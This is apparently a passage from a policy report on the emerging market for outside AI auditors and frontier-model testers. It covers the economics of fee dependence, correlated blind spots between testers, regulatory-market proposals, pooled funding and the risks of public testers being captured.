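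Apollo Research is also preparing for a larger market. In January, it announced that it was leaving its charitable sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation, a commercial company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It thought it would struggle to meet growing demand as a non-profit, and it set up a separate team to sell software that monitors AI agents. As a company, Apollo can raise money from investors. It could also be sold, although it says new governance rules will protect its mission.

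Haize Labs tested models and safeguards for frontier developers. In September, Beacon Software, a Canadian company that owns 45 software businesses, bought it for an undisclosed price. Dina (2026) reports in *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500'* that the Haize team is becoming Beacon's applied AI research group, which will serve businesses "from campgrounds to construction companies". The team will probably have little time left for frontier developers. If so, the sale has removed a supplier from frontier testing without making any of the others larger.

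### The arithmetic of six clients

Rules for company auditors limit how much of their income can come from one client. Under EU law, an auditor that receives more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for three years in a row must discuss the threat to its independence with that company's audit committee. British ethical rules generally bar a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of the firm's income.

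An AI auditor would find it hard to stay within such limits. Suppose six developers each buy one audit a year at the same price. An auditor with c of these clients and no other income receives 1/c of its revenue from each. To keep each client's share below a limit L, it must earn at least this fraction of its revenue elsewhere:

other income ≥ 1 − c × L

| Auditors sharing the six clients | Clients per auditor | Revenue from each client, with no other income | Other income needed for a 15% limit | Other income needed for a 10% limit |
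|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 16.7% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 55% | 70% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 6 | 1 | 100% | 85% | 90% |

Even a monopolist with no other income would exceed both limits. With three auditors, each would have two clients and would need 70% of its revenue from other work to meet the 15% limit. If an audit costs $5 million, each auditor would earn $10 million from its two clients and need about $23 million from elsewhere. In practice the developers would pay different amounts, so an auditor would depend even more on its larger client.

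Adding auditors does not have to make them more dependent on each client if developers share them. If all six developers hired the same three auditors and gave each a third of the work, every auditor would have six clients and receive 16.7% of its revenue from each, as a monopolist would. But this would take 18 contracts instead of six, and each developer would have to show its secrets to three organisations. OpenAI's use of four assessors suggests that some developers might accept this for limited projects.

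A limit on fees therefore favours firms with a lot of other business. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of it. METR and Apollo Research could not get close to so low a share without a large source of other income. METR avoids the problem by relying on donations, and Apollo's monitoring software could help if it sells to many companies that are not frontier AI developers.

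However, a fee limit can miss other commercial ties. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude as part of a partnership to help businesses adopt it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. A damaging evaluation of Claude could make it harder for Accenture to sell its Claude consulting services, which may matter far more to the company than the evaluation fee.

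Some evaluators would exclude such firms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, says that organisations evaluating a developer from the inside should have no other significant commercial business with it. The forum published the letter on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. Its members would gain from a rule that kept out large consultancies, but a firm that evaluates a developer while doing other significant business with it does have a conflict of interest.

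Together, a fee limit and the forum's condition would leave few commercial candidates. An auditor would need plenty of other income, none of it closely tied to the developer. That would probably exclude most large consultancies, because they help their clients use frontier models. A TIC firm such as SGS might qualify if it acquired the expertise.

Both rules also make it more attractive to pay evaluators from a common pool or to use government testers, since the evaluator's income then doesn't depend on one developer. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better than paying Accenture directly, but it is paying directly because no such system exists yet. Government testers are short of staff too. The EU's enforcement unit for frontier models has 36 people, according to Stan's article on the Collibra deal.

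Under either rule, an evaluator would still depend on AI companies for future access. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds the same gap in AEF-1, the forum's independence standard. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it would lose a quarter of its subjects if one of the four that showed it their internal models stopped doing so.

### What could keep more suppliers in the market

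AI tools are making some tests cheaper. For example, METR used agents to read OpenAI's records. This helps small evaluators, but if most of them adopt the same tool, its maker could gain a position like that of compliance platforms in SOC 2 reporting.

National security concerns will probably divide frontier testing by country. Governments are unlikely to let a foreign auditor examine models that help with cyberattacks or weapons research, so the United States, China and perhaps the EU will each want their own testers. That would leave more suppliers worldwide, but a Chinese auditor would not give an American developer any more choice.

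Donors can support an evaluator whose fees don't cover its costs. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress and builds benchmarks, lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. The UK government has an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Funding on this scale could pay for several small teams, though it is small compared with the sums Anthropic and Accenture have announced.

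However, several evaluators may rely on the same donors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members and found recurring funders and board members, and many ties to the effective altruism movement and to AI companies. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Shared donors are not evidence that evaluators reach the same conclusions, but they do mean that one foundation's change of strategy could affect many evaluators' budgets at once.

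Different state laws could also support local specialists, especially in business assurance, where one state's rules on hiring software might create enough work to sustain a firm. Local specialists are less likely for frontier models, because the same few developers would need auditors in Illinois, California and any other state that adopted similar rules, and would rather use one report everywhere.

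### Forecasts for the end of 2029

The market for ordinary business certificates will probably stay fragmented. There is about an 80% chance that the four largest providers will receive less than 40% of worldwide spending on outside AI audits and certificates for business uses. The market for the software that companies use to prepare evidence for those certificates is likely to be more concentrated. There is about a 60% chance that most small companies that obtain a certificate will prepare for it with one of the five most used platforms. These percentages, and those below, are judgements based on the older markets and on this year's deals.

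Large clients could prove the first forecast wrong. If investors or insurers began to ask for an opinion on a company's AI systems as well as its accounts, the Big Four could sell both to companies they already audit, which would give them a large share of the most valuable work. But most clients for AI certificates will be small, and the Big Four have lost market share among small listed companies.

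Frontier testing will probably be much more concentrated. There is about a 70% chance that, outside China, three to six organisations will do most of the outside testing that relies on confidential access. They would probably include a non-profit such as METR, a government institute and a large diversified firm. There is about a 10% chance that one or two organisations will do most of it, which would require developers to stop hiring several evaluators, as they do now. There is about a 20% chance that the work will be spread across more than six organisations.

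The best argument for a wider field is that AI may soon do most of an evaluator's technical work. Expertise would then no longer be scarce, and dozens of small organisations could run tests that only a few can run today. This would not make developers much more willing to share their secrets, though, so most of those organisations would have to work with public models. A law giving qualified auditors a right of access would change this, and would be a good reason to raise the 20%.

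Which type of firm will earn the most is less certain. A diversified firm has about a 60% chance of collecting more fees from frontier developers than any specialist, because it can hire quickly and meet a limit on fees. That forecast would fail if regulators adopted the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other commercial business. Accenture would then have to give up much of its Claude business to keep its role at Anthropic, and the Claude business is probably worth more to it.

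## Which market structure is safest

Three to six organisations seem likely to end up doing most frontier testing. Whether this is safe depends largely on who chooses and pays the testers, who checks their work and how much their methods differ.

### Five designs

Governments could organise the work in at least five ways:

- Under open competition, any firm may offer tests, and each developer chooses and pays its own tester.
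- Under licensing, developers choose and pay one of a few approved firms, and a public inspector checks those firms' work.
- Under a common pool, developers pay a levy, and the pool's manager assigns and pays the testers.
- Under insurer choice, a developer's insurer picks and pays the tester.
- Under public testing, a government body does the tests itself.

The table compares them. The entries are judgements, because nobody has tried all five on the same technology.

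| Design | Rigour | Main route to capture | New methods | Capacity | If one tester fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Weak where developers only need a certificate | Developers reward lenient testers | Many, but often aimed at speed and price | Grows fastest | Clients switch easily, perhaps to another lenient tester |
| Licensed firms | Good if the inspector repeats some tests | The inspector cannot afford to lose a firm | Depends on what the licence requires | Limited by licensing | The remaining firms take on much more work |
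| Common pool | Good, especially for reporting | Pressure on the pool's manager | Good if the manager pays for variety | Steady income, but scarce staff | The manager reassigns the work |
| Insurer choice | Good for losses that the insurer must pay | Insurers that want to sell other policies | Best for common, measurable losses | Limited to what insurers will cover | The insurer hires another |
| Public testing | Potentially good, with legal access | Politicians and former developer staff | Depends on budget and recruitment | Slow to expand | No replacement |

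Hiring a second tester helps less than fixing the first tester's incentives. Suppose two client-paid testers each find 70% of faults but report only half of what they find, for fear of losing the client. Each reports 35% of all faults, and together they report 58% if they work independently. Now suppose a single, equally skilled tester reports 90% of what it finds because the client can neither choose nor dismiss it. That tester reports 63% of all faults. Pollution auditors in Gujarat improved by even more when they were paid from a pooled fund and engineers repeated some of their measurements.

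The law should set the levy that funds a pool, because developers who could vote on the pool's budget might cut it after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing. For example, a 0.1% levy on $100 billion in annual revenue would raise $100 million a year, more than the UK AI Security Institute receives.

An AI developer's insurer loses money when a tester misses a fault that leads to a claim, as did the fire insurers that first supported UL. Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural clients for AI auditors, although two of the group work for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance.

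An insurer bears only part of the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose a policy pays at most $500 million and an accident would cause $50 billion of harm. A $2 million audit that lowers the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points would save society an expected $50 million but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer has no reason to buy it.

Insurers would therefore pay for tests for common, moderate losses, such as those from an AI agent that issues wrong refunds, but would spend too little on tests for rare disasters. Brundage and colleagues also expect insurance to help most with the risks of using AI systems, and less with the much more uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, which leaves them no reason to test it.

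### Two testers with the same blind spot

The benefit of a second tester depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two testers misses 30% of the serious faults in a model. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they run identical tests, they miss the same faults, and the total missed stays at 30%.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If each tester misses a share m of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

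m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

With m at 30%, this is 9% when ρ is 0 and 30% when ρ is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 19.5%, more than twice the figure for independent testers.

Adding more firms that use the same methods soon stops helping. Suppose the standard tests cannot detect 20% of faults, and each firm that uses them misses an eighth of the rest through ordinary error. Each firm then misses 30% of all faults. The table compares groups of these firms with pairs of testers that make independent errors.

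| Who tests the model | Faults that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One firm with the standard tests | 30% |
| Two firms with the standard tests | 21% |
| Ten firms with the standard tests | 20% |
| One firm with the standard tests and a weaker firm with a different method, which misses half of all faults | 15% |
| Two firms with different methods, each of which misses 30% | 9% |

In this example, one mediocre tester with a new method contributes more than nine good testers do with the old one. Ranking the groups by number of firms or by HHI would put them in the wrong order.

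Full independence is hard to achieve, because some faults are harder for every tester to find. Suppose two testers each miss 10% of easy faults and 50% of hard ones, and half the faults are hard. Each tester misses 30% overall. Even if they work separately, 13% of faults will get past both, rather than the 9% expected if their misses were independent. Testers also share blind spots if they use the same AI model to read their evidence, or if the developer withholds the same records from all of them.

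The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body, had such a blind spot when it tested companies' face recognition software. It ran these tests regularly but for years did not measure how results differed between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues report that NIST began to do so only after an outside audit called Gender Shades. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified. A second laboratory running NIST's original test would have missed the problem too.

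### How a checklist reduces variety

Accreditation can make testers more alike. An accreditor needs a standard to judge applicants against, and a fixed list of tests is the easiest to check. If the list takes up 80 days of a 100-day audit, every accredited firm spends those 80 days looking for the same faults. A firm with a promising new method must fit it into the remaining 20 days or persuade the client to pay for more.

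Developers can also learn what is on the list, so a model that scores well on known tests may have improved only on those tests. AI can change within months, while standards often take years to revise. But Brundage and colleagues warn that overly flexible standards invite opinion shopping.

Research on other kinds of inspection supports both concerns. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Belgian auditors made fewer errors after their standards became more rule-based. Other research found that overly detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of learning to handle unusual cases.

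Accreditors could standardise the conditions of a test and leave much of its content open. They could set rules on access, conflicts of interest, record-keeping and publication, and require a short list of tests for well-understood dangers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and adjust the audit's scope when they find something unexpected.

An accreditor can measure testers' skill without prescribing methods by planting faults in a model. If one tester finds 70 of 100 planted faults and another finds 50, the first is probably more skilled, because chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The accreditor could also reward new methods by giving extra credit for faults that no other tester found. It would have to keep changing the planted faults, or testers would specialise in finding those.

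### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) makes the most detailed case for competition among licensed firms. Under this proposal, a government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Every AI company must hire one but can switch to another. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because one that misses the government's target can lose its licence. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

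The proposal encourages private regulators to use different methods. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven of them check whether face recognition works equally well for different demographic groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the software's results, and one uses jury-like panels. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts.

Regulators in a market may use different methods, but a company generally needs only one regulator in each country, so each product is checked by only one method. If the company hires a regulator that audits training data, nobody may look for the faults that a statistical test or a jury would reveal. Governments could fix this by requiring two different methods for the most dangerous systems.

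Outcomes are also harder to measure for frontier AI, because a government cannot wait for biological attacks to happen and count them as it counts car accidents. Hadfield and Clark suggest that an expert group could judge whether a tester's work justifies "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make biological weapons. This is a sensible start, but the experts would again be judging methods rather than outcomes, and they may prefer the methods they already know.

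Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market of regulators. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share, making it easier for developers to switch regulators, and letting regulators serve several countries. National security would restrict cross-border regulation of frontier models. Easy switching is safe only if the government reliably catches lenient regulators, since otherwise it helps developers escape strict ones.

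They reply that overseeing private regulators is easier than overseeing the whole industry, because a government might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. They add that competitors would have a reason to expose each other's cheating. The first argument works for ordinary business software, but frontier AI may have no more developers than regulators, so the government would save little work.

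How a government rewards private regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model from evolutionary game theory to compare two schemes. Under "bounty incentives", a private regulator earns a reward only when it catches unsafe behaviour. Under "vigilant incentives", it earns the reward unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

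Bounties can defeat their own purpose because regulators earn less when developers behave well. Suppose better tests cost a regulator $3 million a year, and each catch earns it $10 million. With a 50% chance of a catch, the expected reward is $5 million, so the tests are worth buying. If developers notice the better tests and behave more carefully, the chance might fall to 10% and the expected reward to $1 million. The regulator then stops paying for the tests, and developers can become reckless again. Vigilant incentives avoid this because a regulator whose clients behave well still gets paid. But they work only if the government can discover faults the regulator missed, so it would need to repeat some tests or plant faults of its own.

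### Who should oversee the testers

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors. It would set standards for the government to approve, inspect audits, accredit auditors and revoke accreditation for poor work. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to check whether the first missed something.

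The PCAOB is also a warning, since the American government has replaced most of its board and cut its budget. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues propose that the body get money from several sources and that several governments appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing. These rules would make it harder for one government to take control, but could also slow decisions. A government that disliked the body could still stop recognising its accreditations.

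Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about who should pay auditors. They wanted progress on alternatives to client payment by the end of 2026, but recommended research rather than a particular model. Their caution is reasonable for a permanent rule, but the evidence for client payment is no better, and every contract developers sign under the White House accord will make it harder to replace. A government could instead run a trial in which a pooled fund pays for some audits and developers pay for the rest, and have a third party repeat a sample of both.

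The audit oversight board that Raji and colleagues propose would have similar powers, and could also require auditors to rotate and forbid them from selling other services to the companies they audit. They are more willing to stop companies from choosing their own auditors, either by having a regulator or accreditor choose or by paying auditors from a central fund. They would also admit more kinds of auditor, including journalists, law firms and public interest groups.

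Some prefer accreditation by a professional body to a government licence, because licensing tends to reduce supply and has mixed effects on quality. Several studies found that changing the licensing requirements for accountants had no meaningful effect on quality. Requiring medical device certifiers to requalify also caused a shortage of them in the EU. But accreditation needs a way to exclude bad testers, and a voluntary scheme cannot stop developers from hiring them.

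A developer might reasonably object to sharing its secrets with a journalist. Raji and colleagues reply that access can be indirect. In NIST's face recognition tests, for example, companies' models run through a custom interface that protects their details. With indirect access, many outsiders could test how a model behaves, while a smaller group with stronger security examined its internals and the company's records.

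The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes licensing and pooled funding. Under the proposal, agencies could also rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes were high. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the developer freely.

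These measures address opinion shopping more directly than the state laws do, but most of them are options rather than firm recommendations. A rating based on public reasoning would also reward clear explanations without showing how many faults an evaluator had missed. Anthropic already works with outside evaluators, so compulsory evaluation would probably cost it less than it would cost some of its rivals.

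The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that OpenAI had published eight days earlier. It says the framework describes preemption, under which federal law would override state laws, in far more detail than it describes the institutions that would assess models. This imbalance is risky because states could lose their own audit rules before a working federal system replaced them.

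### When the government should do the tests

Stein and colleagues propose dividing the work between public and private testers. They compared nine audit systems, almost all American, and sorted auditors into four types: public bodies, outside auditors appointed by a public body, outside auditors chosen by the audited company, and the company's own staff. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where failures could seriously harm people outside the company, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, and claims were costly to check.

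By this logic, public bodies should take part directly when testing for critical AI risks requires access to a model's internals. In a private market under public oversight, firms could audit AI companies' governance and security and run simpler tests that need only a model's outputs. Private firms would then do much of the work without being responsible for the most sensitive tests.

The study describes who does audits in each industry but does not measure how well the audits work. A public body with formal responsibility may still do little of the checking. Aviation, for instance, is among the industries with the most public involvement. Yet Hadfield and Clark cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of failed oversight, because the American aviation regulator was short of money and relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems.

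Staffing would be a serious constraint. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. Anthropic's framework lists four main risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Testing six developers for all four risks at the same time, with a dozen people per test, would require 288 people. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff.

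Hadfield and Clark also argue that public employees lack the incentives to invent new ways of testing. This is too sweeping, since the UK institute created Inspect, software for running AI evaluations. Stein and colleagues recommend Inspect as a way to help other testers, but if most testers come to rely on it, a flaw in the software could affect all their results.

### How a public tester can be captured

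A public tester relies on politicians' support instead of developers' fees. A government that sees AI as a race may press its tester to approve a domestic model quickly. The government could also use a bad test result to punish a company that has criticised it. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants any power to block models limited to four specified risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

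Anthropic's framework sets out possible safeguards. An agency might have to ask a court for a remedy instead of imposing one, and treat models with equal capabilities alike. Under another option, the agency could act only on specific violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could argue that an evaluator lacked competence, independence, time or access, but it could not overrule a competent evaluator that wrongly found a model safe. This would limit political abuse but make a blind spot shared by evaluators more dangerous.

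Secrecy is a second problem. A public tester has good reason to hide details that could help someone build a weapon, but secrecy also hides weak tests and political interference. Raji and colleagues suggest a register of audit reports, with summaries available to the public or to vetted readers. For classified tests, a legislature's audit office could read the full report and say whether the published summary was fair.

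A third risk comes from staff moving between developers and testers. Paul Christiano, for example, worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, founded the research centre that METR grew out of, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the American institute that is now CAISI. Such experience is valuable and is not evidence of bias, but a tester who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to criticise it, especially if the developer pays much more than the government.

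Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who holds no shares in the company, when experts are too scarce to require a long wait between working for a developer and working for an auditor. This helps with people who have just left a developer, but not with those who plan to join one. A government could pay its former testers during a waiting period before they join a developer, so that the wait doesn't make recruitment even harder.

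### What depends on the number of testers

Some protections work regardless of how many testers there are. The most valuable are probably paying testers from money the developer does not control, which removes a reason to hide faults, and having someone else repeat part of their work, which makes it riskier to hide or overlook faults. Port inspections provide a similar second check on ship classification, although the shipowner still pays the classification society.

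A legal right of access comes next, because even an honest and skilled tester cannot find faults in evidence it never sees. Testers also need the right to report serious findings directly to a regulator, so that a developer cannot hide them. These protections matter most when there are few testers, because developers and the public then have no alternative.

Other protections, such as random assignment and rotation, need several competent testers. Rotation may be worthwhile even though each new tester has to learn about the company. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of almost 17,000 supplier audits that found auditors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before.

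A regulator also cannot credibly threaten to suspend a tester unless other testers have the capacity to take over its work. This depends on how many firms can do each kind of test. When only one of six firms can test for deception, the others cannot replace it if it fails.

The variety of methods depends only partly on the number of firms. One organisation could employ two teams with different methods, but they would share a budget and a director, who might close the less fashionable team. A reasonable minimum for each critical risk is two separate organisations with different methods, plus a third that could take over if one failed. The same organisations could cover several risks, so the market might not need many firms.

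The safest of these arrangements for frontier AI is probably a mixture. A pool would pay a few private testers, chosen partly because their methods differ, while a public body would run the most sensitive tests and repeat a sample of the private ones. Some private testers would also repeat part of the public body's work, since a government tester can have blind spots too. Most business uses of AI do not justify this expense. A government could leave those to open competition and spend its money on repeating a small random sample of tests and publishing each firm's results.
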